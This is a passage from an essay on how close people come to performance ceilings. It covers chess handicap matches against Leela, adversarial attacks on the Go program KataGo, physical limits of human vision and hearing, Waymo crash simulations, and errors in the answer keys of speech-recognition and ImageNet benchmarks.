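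Draws between people are even harder to interpret, because many players prefer a safe half point to a risky chance at a full one. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* finds fewer draws than usual in a set of recent games between top players, and attributes this partly to the 2026 Candidates Tournament, where a win was worth far more than a draw. The draw rate can also rise when players prepare better. In *Technology Shocks*, 36 of the 38 months after the Stockfish release had more draws than any month before the pandemic. Players may have learned from the better engine, but the study could not observe who used it or separate its effect from other changes in how people prepared during the interruption.

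Correspondence chess offers a cleaner comparison, since most of its events allow players to consult engines. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) finds that draws become more likely as the two players' average rating rises. Draws among the top players were so common that the old rating system could no longer properly distinguish between them. A player with an engine and several days for each move seems to be near the ceiling of chess, at least in the sense that no one can currently exploit any remaining mistakes, but the same player is not near it in a timed game over the board.

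### Chess: what handicaps can show

Once an engine wins nearly every game against champions, the score can't show how much better it is. The gap can instead be measured by starting the engine without one of its pieces and finding which handicap makes the match even.

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander uses this measure as an analogy for how much room forecasters have to improve. He writes that when machines first overtook the best humans, a one-pawn handicap was enough to make up the difference, and that the figure has since risen to 2.4 pawns. He concludes that top human play is at least that far from optimal.

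The best check on this figure is *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), from the people behind Leela Chess Zero, a free neural-network engine with special versions for giving handicaps. It describes an event with 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. The human players had an average rating of 2166, a strong club standard, and the best was an international master rated 2463. They had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed on a single home computer. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

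From this and other results, the report estimates that Leela would be even with a player rated about 2400 if it gave up a rook, and with a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 if it gave up a knight. It values the rook at about 4 pawns and the knight at about 3 in the starting position, whereas the usual values in beginners' books are for the endgame. So 200 rating points are worth about one pawn. If the same rate holds at higher ratings, a player rated 2800, near the top of the world list, would need a handicap of about 2 pawns to be even with Leela, and a handicap of 2.4 pawns would correspond to a rating of about 2720. Alexander's figure is therefore about right for elite players in slow games.

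This check is rough because two points always lie on a straight line and the estimate for the knight rests on few slow games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) announced the first knight-odds match at a slow time control, against a former US champion rated 2473. In the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the Leela handicap bots, reported that Benjamin led 4–3 with one game to play. That suggests a break-even point slightly below Benjamin's rating at the time, rather than 2600, although Leela's handicap play has improved since. Earlier in the same thread, Blass and Kaufman (2024) recall that the engine Rybka played Benjamin with a handicap of one pawn in 2007.

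The numbers are very different at faster speeds. Kaufman (*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, Leela Chess Zero, 2026) offered $300 to the first strong titled player to make a winning score in 30 consecutive blitz games when Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded by 20 points to 14. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman) lists three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, another top blitz player.

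| Handicap | Value in pawns | Speed | Human side | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | about 4 | Slow | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | about 4 | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Knight | about 3 | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | about 4 | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen for knight | about 5 | Blitz | Xiong | Lost 14–20 |
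| Queen | about 8 | Bullet | Nakamura | Drawn match |

(The value of queen for knight is a simple subtraction. Blitz here means about three minutes each, and bullet is faster still.)

In a footnote, Alexander mentions an AI model's confident prediction that no program could ever win with a queen handicap, and its estimate that the limit of perfect play is 3 to 5 pawns above human grandmasters. The drawn bullet match shows that this can't be true at every speed. How far people are from the ceiling depends on how long they have to think. For games at rook odds, the Jerusalem report puts the difference between blitz and slow play at about 600 rating points. Some of Leela's advantage in fast games therefore comes from the limited speed of human thought.

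Handicaps partly measure how well a machine exploits human weaknesses, so 2.4 pawns is not exactly the distance between champions and perfect play. A position without a knight is almost certainly lost against perfect defence. For a perfect player in the narrow sense, every move in a lost position is equally good, since they all lose. Leela wins such games because it chooses the moves that people find hardest to answer. It plays for closed positions where an extra piece is hard to use, or keeps the board so complicated that its opponent eventually overlooks something.

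In March 2024, a version of Leela using its normal network played a series of fast games against grandmaster David Navara without one of its knights, and lost six, won two and drew two. In December, a version with a network trained for handicap games played Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, and won six, lost one and drew seven. In those nine months Leela had become much better at exploiting human mistakes, but not necessarily closer to perfect play. The handicap an engine can give a person is best understood as a lower limit on what the best possible opponent could give, and it may keep growing after engines stop improving at ordinary chess.

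Human players look better when an engine analyzes their individual moves. The Jerusalem report used Stockfish to score each player's accuracy on a scale up to 100. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97, and some players lost with 90 to 92 despite their extra rook. By the judgment of Stockfish, which is itself imperfect, these players made good moves most of the time and lost because of a handful of errors. Small differences per move add up. If a player has a 99% chance of avoiding a losing mistake on each move, the chance of avoiding one for 40 moves is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. At 99.9% per move, it is 96%. Champions can therefore make good moves at a rate very near the ceiling and still get results far below it, so how much they could improve depends on whether the task is scored by moves or by results.

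### Go: a strong program with a serious weakness

In Go, the weaker player takes a handicap by placing extra stones on the board before the game begins. Long before programs could compete with them, professionals guessed how many stones they would need against a perfect player, "the god of Go", and a common answer was about three. In January 2018 Ke Jie, then widely regarded as the best human player, took two stones against Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, and lost. One game is weak evidence, but Fine Art was itself imperfect, so professionals may well need more than three stones against a perfect player.

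The programs are certainly imperfect. KataGo is a free Go program far stronger than any professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes another program built only to find KataGo's weaknesses. In its most effective attack, called a cyclic attack, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounds it, and KataGo doesn't recognise the danger until it is too late. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions for each move. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned to carry it out without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

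KataGo's developer then added games of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that a newly trained attacker, using another ring-shaped attack, still won 56% of games against a version that examined 65,536 positions per move. The original attack had won more often, so the extra training reduced the weakness. According to the paper, a person can easily handle the shapes involved.

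A program can therefore be far better than people and still be well below the ceiling. In ordinary games KataGo looks almost unbeatable, much as Hyperborean looked nearly perfect against Cepheus, because ordinary opponents don't steer the game toward positions it plays badly. The attack also shows that a superhuman program can lack skills that people have. On positions with large rings, a competent amateur is better than a program that would easily beat the world champion, and a perfect player would have to be at least as good as both.

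### How far the evidence from games goes

Games are unusually easy for machines to learn. The rules never change, every game ends with an undisputed result, and a program can play millions of games against itself for the price of electricity. Some of Alexander's readers objected to his use of chess on these grounds. He replied that he was asking how near people get to the best possible play, and that it doesn't matter whether machines could learn another skill as easily. He is right that practice doesn't change what the best possible play is. But it does affect how much room for improvement we can see, because in a game nobody has solved, the only evidence that better play than the champions' is possible is a player who beats them.

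People have the same advantages in games, on a smaller scale. Chess masters have had centuries of fixed rules, clear results and written records of earlier games, yet their play fell at least two pawns short of the ceiling. In tasks with slower and less clear feedback, people have had less chance to correct their mistakes and might be further from the ceiling. But unlike in chess, the outcomes of those tasks often depend on things nobody can know in advance, which would lower the ceiling.

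## Do human senses and reactions reach the limits of physics?

Physics sets the ceiling for many tasks of seeing and hearing, which makes it easier to find than the ceiling in chess, where nobody has worked out perfect play. Light arrives in separate packets called photons, heat keeps air molecules in constant random motion, and every lens blurs its image a little. Scientists can measure these effects and calculate the best performance they allow. People get close to that limit on a few simple tasks but fall well short on others, and a machine doesn't have to work with human eyes and ears.

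### Seeing a few photons

*Energy, Quanta, and Vision* (1942), by Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne, reports the classic experiment on seeing dim light. The observers sat in the dark until their eyes had fully adapted, then watched for blue-green flashes lasting a thousandth of a second. The flashes fell on a part of the retina rich in rods, the cells that respond to dim light. To see a flash 60% of the time, observers needed 54 to 148 photons at the surface of the eye. The team estimated that the rods absorbed only 5 to 14 of these.

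Hecht and his colleagues then checked this figure by a second method, which relies on the randomness of light. A lamp that delivers six photons on average will sometimes deliver three and sometimes nine. Suppose an observer sees a flash whenever the rods absorb at least six photons. That observer will see 8% of flashes that average three absorbed photons, 55% of those that average six, and 98% of those that average twelve. If the observer needed more photons, the percentage would rise more steeply as the light got brighter, so the researchers could infer the number needed from the steepness. For the three observers they tested this way, the number was five to seven.

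The photons in such a flash land on about 350 rods, according to *Human Visual System as a Double-Slit Single Photon Interference Sensor*. If six photons land at random among 350 rods, the chance that any two hit the same rod is about 4%. One photon must therefore be enough to make a rod respond, and no light detector can respond to less than one photon.

*How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes* (2025) explains that whether people in the 1942 experiment reported a faint flash depended almost entirely on whether their rods had absorbed enough photons. The experimenters could set the average number of photons in a flash but not the number in a particular flash, so an observer who missed a flash often hadn't made a mistake.

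It is less clear why people need five photons when a rod needs only one. Another experimenter, van der Velden, put the threshold at two. In 1956 Horace Barlow explained the disagreement by pointing out that the retina also produces false signals in complete darkness. An observer who is willing to report a flash on weak evidence will detect fainter flashes, but will also report some that never happened. The threshold is therefore partly a choice, and the noise limits how well anyone can avoid both missed flashes and false reports.

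Later measurements also vary widely between people. *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* (2013) found that its participants needed an average of 65 absorbed photons to see a flash half the time, with a range from 17 to 244. The person who needed 244 complained of tired eyes. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* reports that published estimates range from a few photons to several tens, and warns that the models used to calculate them are poorly constrained. The best observers may be close to the limit, but others may not be.

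Testing whether people can see a single photon requires a special light source, because an ordinary lamp doesn't reliably emit exactly one. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, used a crystal that occasionally turns one photon into two. When a camera detected one of the pair, the experimenters knew the other was on its way to the observer's eye. Each trial had two short intervals, and the observer said which one contained the light and how confident they were. Three trained men in their twenties did 30,767 trials, of which 2,420 had a confirmed single photon. They were right in 51.6% of those trials, and in 60% of the ones where they were most confident, while guessing would give 50%.

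A score of 51.6% looks terrible, but nobody with human eyes could have done much better. Tinsley and colleagues estimate that the photon produced a signal in the retina in only about 6% of these trials. A perfect decision-maker would get those right and have to guess the rest, so even with no noise at all it would score

0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.53.

The ceiling was therefore about 53%. The measured score has a standard error of one percentage point, so it is consistent with the ceiling and at most barely inconsistent with guessing. The high-confidence answers are better evidence that people saw something, since guessing would produce a result that good about once in a thousand times.

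Even so, the question is still open. *Processing of single-photon responses* points out that another experiment with a single-photon source concluded that people detected hardly any of the signals. *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* (2024) argues that the retina sacrifices single-photon detection to represent differences in brightness more accurately. If so, human vision falls short of the physical limit on one task because it evolved to do well on another, and a machine built only to detect photons would not need to make that compromise.

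### Faint sounds and fine detail

The physicist William Bialek argued in a 1987 review that performance near the physical limits is a general principle of the senses. *Optimization principles and the physical limits to biological function* (Bialek, 2004) summarises the evidence, which includes "eyes that count single photons" and ears that detect vibrations about as large as Brownian motion, the random jostling caused by heat. A tone of 1,000 hertz at the standard threshold of hearing moves the air back and forth by about a hundredth of a nanometre, roughly a tenth of the width of an atom. If the ear were much more sensitive, it would mostly pick up thermal noise. This comparison is rough, because the amount of noise depends on the range of frequencies the ear picks up.

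The limit on sharpness of vision can be calculated more exactly. Light spreads out as it passes through the pupil, so a very fine pattern of stripes turns into an even grey on the retina. With green light and a pupil 2 mm wide, this happens at about 63 pairs of light and dark stripes per degree of the visual field. The cones, the cells at the centre of the retina that we use for fine detail, are about 1/120 of a degree apart. It takes at least two of them to register a light stripe and the dark one beside it, so they can represent at most about 60 pairs per degree. People with the sharpest sight can make out 50 to 60 pairs in good conditions, about twice as fine as normal (20/20) vision requires, so their eyes have almost no room to improve on this task.

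A physical limit on one task may not apply to another. The spacing of the cones limits how fine a pattern people can resolve, but they can tell that two lines are slightly out of alignment even when the offset is much smaller than one cone. This ability, called hyperacuity, is possible because the blurred image of a line covers several cones, whose combined responses show where its centre is. Bialek describes an extreme example in the blowfly. Within 30 milliseconds, one of its nerve cells registers movements of about 0.06 degrees, a twentieth of the spacing between the detectors in the fly's eye. He and his colleague calculated the limit set by blur and the random arrival of photons, and found that the fly was very close to it.

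Each of these ceilings applies only to a particular kind of eye or ear. Wedge-tailed eagles see detail more than twice as fine as people do, because their eyes are built differently. A telescope lens 200 mm wide is 100 times as wide as a 2 mm pupil, so in principle it can resolve detail 100 times as fine, and it collects 10,000 times as much light. The best superconducting detectors register more than 90% of the photons that reach them, while the eyes in the 1942 experiment used only about 10%. An array of microphones can average out noise that a single ear can't. A machine that receives only the signals from a human retina is bound by the human ceiling, but a machine built to detect a distant light can use a telescope.

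### Measuring how well people use a signal

To separate the quality of the eye from the quality of the decision, researchers compare people with an ideal observer, a calculated decision-maker that uses all the information in a signal. They usually express performance as d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). This is the average difference that a target makes to the signal, divided by the signal's random spread. The human observer's efficiency is then

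efficiency = (d′ human / d′ ideal)².

Suppose the task is to say which of two patches of random dots has extra dots. An ordinary patch has 100 dots on average, with a standard deviation of √100 = 10, and the target patch has 20 more. The ideal observer counts every dot, so its d′ is 20/10 = 2, and it is right 92% of the time. A person who is right 84% of the time has a d′ of about 1.4 and an efficiency of (1.4/2)² = 0.49, or about half.

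Squaring the ratio makes efficiency correspond to the share of the evidence used. A person with an efficiency of one half does as well as an ideal observer that looks at only half of each patch. That observer would have to find 10 extra dots among about 50, so its d′ would be 10/√50, which is also about 1.4.

The room for improvement can look very different when measured by efficiency rather than accuracy. The table shows how often an observer picks the correct patch out of two when the target is faint (ideal d′ of 2) and when it is clear (ideal d′ of 10).

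| Efficiency | Correct, faint target | Correct, clear target |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 67% | 98.7% |
| 1% | 56% | 76% |

When the target is clear, a person who uses only a tenth of the evidence still gets nearly everything right. A machine could be ten times as efficient and improve on the person's accuracy by only about one percentage point. In fog or at a great distance, the same machine would do far better than the person.

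### Where people are efficient and where they are not

The dot example is based on a 1978 experiment in which Barlow asked people to detect changes in the density of random dot patterns. Their efficiency was about 50% under the best conditions. Arthur Burgess and colleagues, in *Efficiency of Human Visual Signal Discrimination* (1981), found efficiencies above 50% for simple patterns hidden in visual noise, like the static on an old television. The observers knew exactly what they were looking for, which is when human vision comes closest to ideal.

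People are much less efficient at recognising letters and objects. Studies of letters in visual noise have often found efficiencies of around 10%, although the figure depends on the typeface and the conditions. Bosco Tjan and colleagues (1995) measured efficiencies below 10% for simple solid shapes such as cones and pyramids. Denis Pelli, Bart Farell and Deborah Moore found in *The Remarkable Inefficiency of Word Recognition* (2003) that efficiency for a word is inversely proportional to its length. An ideal observer would compare the whole word with every word it might be, but people apparently have to identify each letter separately, even in very common three-letter words. Practice hasn't brought readers near the ceiling on this task, but they still read well because printed text is easy to see.

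Combining information from two senses is a more complicated task that people can do well. Marc Ernst and Martin Banks (2002) had people judge the height of a ridge by sight, by touch and by both together. The best way to combine two noisy estimates is to give more weight to the more reliable one. If a person's judgments by sight have a typical error of 3 mm and those by touch have one of 4 mm, the best combination gives sight 64% of the weight, and its error is

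√(3² × 4² / (3² + 4²)) = 2.4 mm.

Ernst and Banks measured how well people judged by sight alone and by touch alone, then used these measurements to predict how well they would do with both. The results were close to the predictions, and people relied more on touch as the experimenters made the image noisier. The calculation takes the errors of each sense as given, so the results show that people combined the two estimates about as well as possible, but not whether either estimate could have been better.

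Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison's *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018) reviews many experiments in which people fell short of ideal performance. People demand too much or too little evidence before reporting a target. They often answer too quickly or too slowly for the rewards on offer, misjudge how confident they should be, and give the wrong weights to different sources of information. Rahnev and Denison also criticise claims of optimality, because researchers can often make behaviour look optimal by choosing suitable assumptions about an observer's noise, expectations and goals. They would rather have detailed models of what observers do than more arguments about whether it is optimal.

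Their criticism matters because counting a person's inattention as noise in the signal lowers the calculated ceiling, which makes the person appear to be near it. A machine without such lapses would exceed that ceiling. Comparisons in which the experimenters add the noise themselves are more trustworthy, because they know exactly what information the screen contained. In those comparisons, even the best results show people leaving up to half the evidence unused.

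### Information that nobody had noticed

Researchers can calculate an ideal observer only if they know how the target affects the signal. For most real images nobody knows this, and people may miss information without suspecting it is there.

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained a neural network on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients to predict the risk of heart disease. They also tested whether the network could tell a patient's sex. Eye specialists knew of no sign of this in such photographs, so they would presumably have had to guess. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the network would correctly tell which was which about 97% of the time. It also estimated patients' ages with an average error of a little over three years.

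The specialists could see the photographs perfectly well, but probably nobody had ever tried to learn this skill, since a doctor can find out a patient's sex without looking at the back of the eye. With training, people might learn to do it to some extent. Human performance at the level of chance was not evidence that the ceiling on the task was 50%, although before 2018 an expert could easily have said so, on the grounds that a retinal photograph contains no information about sex.

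The network's results don't show where the ceiling is, either. It correctly ranked only about 71% of pairs made up of one smoker and one non-smoker. Smoking may leave few traces in the retina, or a better network might find more of them. As with chess engines, the best score so far is only a lower limit on what is possible.

### Reactions and unavoidable crashes

People take about a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and longer if they have to decide what to do. Physics would allow a much faster response. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, far slower than a wire, and the brain is far from the physical limits of computation. Reaction time is therefore a human-specific limit, and it can matter a great deal in driving.

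Even a driver who reacted instantly couldn't avoid every crash, because a car needs distance to stop. A car travelling at 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second) and braking at 8.3 metres per second squared needs about 24 metres, or about 44 metres if the driver takes one second to react. If another car blocks the road 35 metres ahead, a driver who reacts instantly will stop in time, but one who takes a second will hit it. At 15 metres, neither driver could stop in time, and both would have to steer around the other car or crash.

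*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) tested how often reaction speed determines whether a crash happens. The researchers work for Waymo, the driverless taxi company, and first released the study in 2022, so it tested an older version of Waymo's system. They started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Engineers reconstructed as many as the records allowed, and 72 met the study's conditions, which excluded roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour. The researchers then simulated these crashes with Waymo's system in place of one of the original drivers.

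In 52 simulations, the system replaced the driver whose unexpected move, such as running a red light, had led to the crash. It avoided all 52 crashes by not making that move. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 20 of these crashes by slowing down or taking other precautions early enough that it needed no emergency action. In three, another vehicle hit it from behind, and nothing it did could have helped. The remaining 16 required emergency braking or steering.

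For those 16 cases, Scanlon and colleagues compared the system with a model of a sober human driver who is always looking at the danger. They based the model's reaction times and manoeuvres on recordings of real crashes and near misses. No actual person drives so consistently. Waymo's system avoided 12 of the 16 crashes and the human model avoided 10. The system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, against 84% for the model, mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of the crashes that the model failed to avoid, it hadn't begun to brake or steer before the impact.

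So an attentive human could avoid 10 of these crashes, and the ceiling is between 12 and 16. The researchers don't say whether the last four were physically unavoidable. They used deliberately pessimistic delays for Waymo's system, so a faster system might have avoided some of those four. They do say that no road user can currently avoid every collision, because of physical and other limits on performance. The sample is also tiny, and a difference of two crashes in Waymo's simulation of its own system is weak evidence of how much the system outperforms people.

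The comparison also favours the human model, which takes over only once the danger has arisen, with the car travelling at the speed Waymo's system had chosen. Most of the system's advantage over the original drivers came from what it did before the danger arose, such as keeping to the speed limit, giving way and leaving enough space. People can do all of these things, so a careful driver without superhuman reflexes would have avoided the failures that led to many of the deaths.

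Waymo's record on public roads is much larger, with more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The company's figures to March 2026 show that the reduction varies greatly with the type of crash.

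| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| Involving only one vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97% |
| With pedestrians | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 139 | 73 | −48% |

The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, as one would expect if the car in front can do little to prevent them. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)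 reports that, overall, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles serious enough for a police report, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. In Los Angeles County, 82 of the 186 Waymo crashes reported so far this year happened while the car was stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

These figures compare Waymo with the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, whereas headroom is measured from the best human result. Waymo says a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be useful, but that nobody knows how many miles such people drive or how often they crash. Its figures also leave out freeways, cover cities with little snow, and don't fully account for the time of day. The figures are strong evidence that machines can drive more safely than people usually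 do in these conditions, but the best human drivers may be much closer to the ceiling than an 82% reduction suggests.

That ceiling depends on who drives the other cars. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), an early report on the company's tests, found that another road user had made an error in nearly all of Waymo's collisions, including all eight of the most severe. However good the driver of a car waiting at a red light is, they can't prevent a truck from hitting them from behind, but the truck's driver can. If machines drove both vehicles, many crashes that one of them couldn't avoid alone would not happen.

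## What is the best possible score when the answer key is uncertain or wrong?

Most tests of AI systems compare the system's answers with an answer key, usually written by people. If the key contains mistakes, a perfect system will not get full marks, and a flawed system that makes the same mistakes can score higher than the perfect one.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50. A careful person answers 98% of the questions correctly, whether or not the key is right. A machine answers 98% of the 950 questions with a correct key correctly, but it has picked up the habits of the people who wrote the key and repeats 30 of their 50 mistakes.

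| Test-taker | Matches the key where it is right (950) | Matches the key where it is wrong (50) | Test score | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 950 | 0 | 95.0% | 100% |
| Careful person | 931 | 0 | 93.1% | 98.0% |
| Copying machine | 931 | 30 | 96.1% | at most 95.1% |

The machine gets the highest score although it is the least accurate of the three. Someone who saw only the scores would think it had overtaken people, but it makes more than twice as many mistakes as the careful person.

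Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. If a photograph shows a desk and a lamp and the key counts only one as correct, a perfect observer has to guess which one the labeller chose. If 100 of 1,000 photographs are like this, the observer should get about 50 of them wrong, so the best expected score is again 95%. A machine that has learned which object labellers tend to prefer can beat that score without seeing anything the observer missed.

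### Machines that copy the key

Speech recognition provides a real example. Its usual measure, the word error rate, is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the key. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, studied 11 speech recognisers on VoxPopuli, a widely used set of recordings from the European Parliament. They looked for places where several accurate recognisers all disagreed with the key in the same way, and found 1,113 likely errors in the key, affecting about 3% of the words. Corrections made by people included 93% of these likely errors.

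The six recognisers with the lowest error rates, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the answer key's errors, while those with error rates of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. For example, the key regularly leaves out the words "thank you, Mr President" at the start of a speech, and the top recognisers tend to leave them out too, although they are audible on the recording. Reproducing 30% of the errors instead of 10% would lower a recogniser's error rate by roughly 0.6 percentage points (20% of 3%), which is much of the gap between the two groups.

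Lebryk and colleagues also silenced numbers in the recordings. On LibriSpeech, a test made from audiobooks, the top models still wrote the exact missing number up to about 40% of the time. Context can help with some numbers, but several recognisers did worse when an unfamiliar voice read the same sentences, which suggests they were partly responding to the sound of the test recordings. On newly recorded speeches, they mostly wrote what the speaker said. So the copying raises their test scores without making them better or worse at ordinary transcription. Lebryk and colleagues point out that any model with an error rate below 3% on VoxPopuli must be reproducing mistakes in the key.

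### Human parity on the telephone

The best-known claim of human parity in speech recognition concerns two sets of recorded telephone calls. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. For years, researchers cited a human error rate of 4% on such calls, a figure they could trace only to a "personal communication".

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, measured the human error rate themselves. Microsoft, where they worked, sent recordings to professional transcribers every week, and one week they added the test recordings without telling the transcribers. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the result. The transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's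 system.

Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM thought the human error rates looked too high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they hired three transcribers with good records, taught them the conventions behind the key, and had a fourth check their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, compared with 5.5% and 10.3% for IBM's system. They called parity "a distant dream" on CallHome, though by this standard the system was close to it on Switchboard.

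Both teams may have been right about the people they measured. Microsoft's system matched a normal commercial service, and IBM's fell short of a carefully chosen expert. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) notes that IBM chose its best transcriber using scores from the test itself, which slightly inflates the human result. But it also says that people could do better with more transcribers, or by discussing their disagreements. Headroom depends on the best human result, and nobody had decided how much effort people should put into producing it.

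The same paper compared the mistakes of Microsoft's system with those of the human transcribers. Speakers who were hard for one were usually hard for the other, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. Both mostly made mistakes on short words such as "it", "and" and "was". Conference visitors who saw a human and a machine transcript of the same sentence correctly told which was which 188 times out of 353, or 53%, not significantly better than guessing. Readers could reasonably have concluded that people and machines had reached the same ceiling, and that the remaining errors came from mumbling and bad telephone lines.

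Many of the errors came from the key. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues had a professional linguist listen to the recordings again and correct the reference transcripts. Most of the corrections restored contractions. A computer script had expanded them all, so the key had "I am" even where the speaker said "I'm". Faria and colleagues also changed the scoring rules for sounds such as "um" and "uh-huh". These changes lowered the error rate of a newer IBM system from 4.63% to 2.30%, although its transcripts had not changed.

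| Switchboard comparison | Answer key | Human error rate | Machine error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Original | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| Saon and colleagues | Original | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Faria and colleagues | Corrected | 4.3% | 2.3% |

The human figure in the last row belongs to the better of two high-quality commercial services, so a hand-picked expert might narrow the gap. People also tend to skip words that add nothing, such as the repetitions in "I, I, I think". Of the words that the better human service did write down, 97.5% were correct, against 98.1% for IBM's system. IBM's system also benefited from recordings already cut into separate utterances and from training data that included most of the speakers in the test. It probably surpassed ordinary professional transcription on this test, but by less than the error rates suggest.

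### Speech recognition now

Machines now do better than ordinary listeners on some difficult recordings. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to transcribe noisy speech and let them replay it as often as they liked. The listeners' word accuracy (100% minus the error rate) was 85.6%, while the two best recognisers reached 94% and 95%. On clean recordings, the listeners averaged 95.1% and the same recognisers reached 97% and 98%. The listeners weren't professional transcribers, and the sentences in each recording were largely unrelated, which made it harder to guess a missing word from context.

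The results are mixed elsewhere. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), people listened for licence plate numbers over badly degraded radio links. They did significantly better than Google's recogniser in every condition, but a system based on OpenAI's Whisper beat them in some conditions with short interruptions.

*A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports that a recogniser's transcripts differed from human ones by 5.14%, while two human transcripts of the same recordings differed by 2.57%. The paper calls the gap modest, but when two people disagree, either may be wrong. If both make mistakes at the same rate and rarely make the same ones, each is wrong on about 1.3% of words. Errors in the human transcript then account for about 1.3 points of the machine's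 5.14%, and the machine's own errors account for the other 3.9 points, about three times the human rate.

The same reasoning shows why disagreement between people is a poor estimate of the ceiling. A perfect recogniser would differ from one person's transcript by about 1.3%, half as much as a second person does. But if people tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree with each other more than with the correct transcript, and the perfect recogniser will look worse than it is.

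Some differences between a transcript and the answer key are not mistakes. According to *asr_eval* (2026), 1–2% of the words in clear speech can be written in more than one way, so up to about half of a 3% error rate may be spurious. In conversation, it can be impossible to determine the correct transcript. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that read speech comes with the text the speaker was reading, but the only answer key for a conversation is what human listeners think they heard.

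### Photographs with more than one right answer

ImageNet, which computer vision researchers used for years to measure progress, has the same problems. Its main test set has 50,000 photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) had people judge which labels fitted each photograph. The researchers ended up with 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. They threw out the other 3,163 photographs, about 6%, because these had no label left after the check.

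*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that in nearly a third of photographs showing several objects, the official label does not match the object that people pick as the main one. Yet models predicted the official label much more often than they would have by choosing one of the objects at random. They had probably learned something about how the labels were chosen, like the machine in the first table.

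In 2020 Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues compared models with people on a fairer version of the test, which accepted any label that fitted. Five people trained for the task, which involves telling apart more than a hundred breeds of dog. Only the newest models matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories of objects, where knowledge of breeds and species doesn't help, the people were 4 percentage points ahead of the best model. Their lead grew to 10 points on a second set of photographs, collected later in the same way, because only the models did worse on the new photographs.

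Two years later, for *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), experts reviewed the mistakes that leading models still made. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) summarises reviews of this kind as finding that nearly half of the apparent mistakes were valid alternative labels, but about 40% were errors that a person would easily spot. Today's models presumably make fewer such errors. In 2022, though, the score understated how good the models were and hid mistakes that few people would make, so a single claim of parity could not describe their performance well.

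### Weak human baselines

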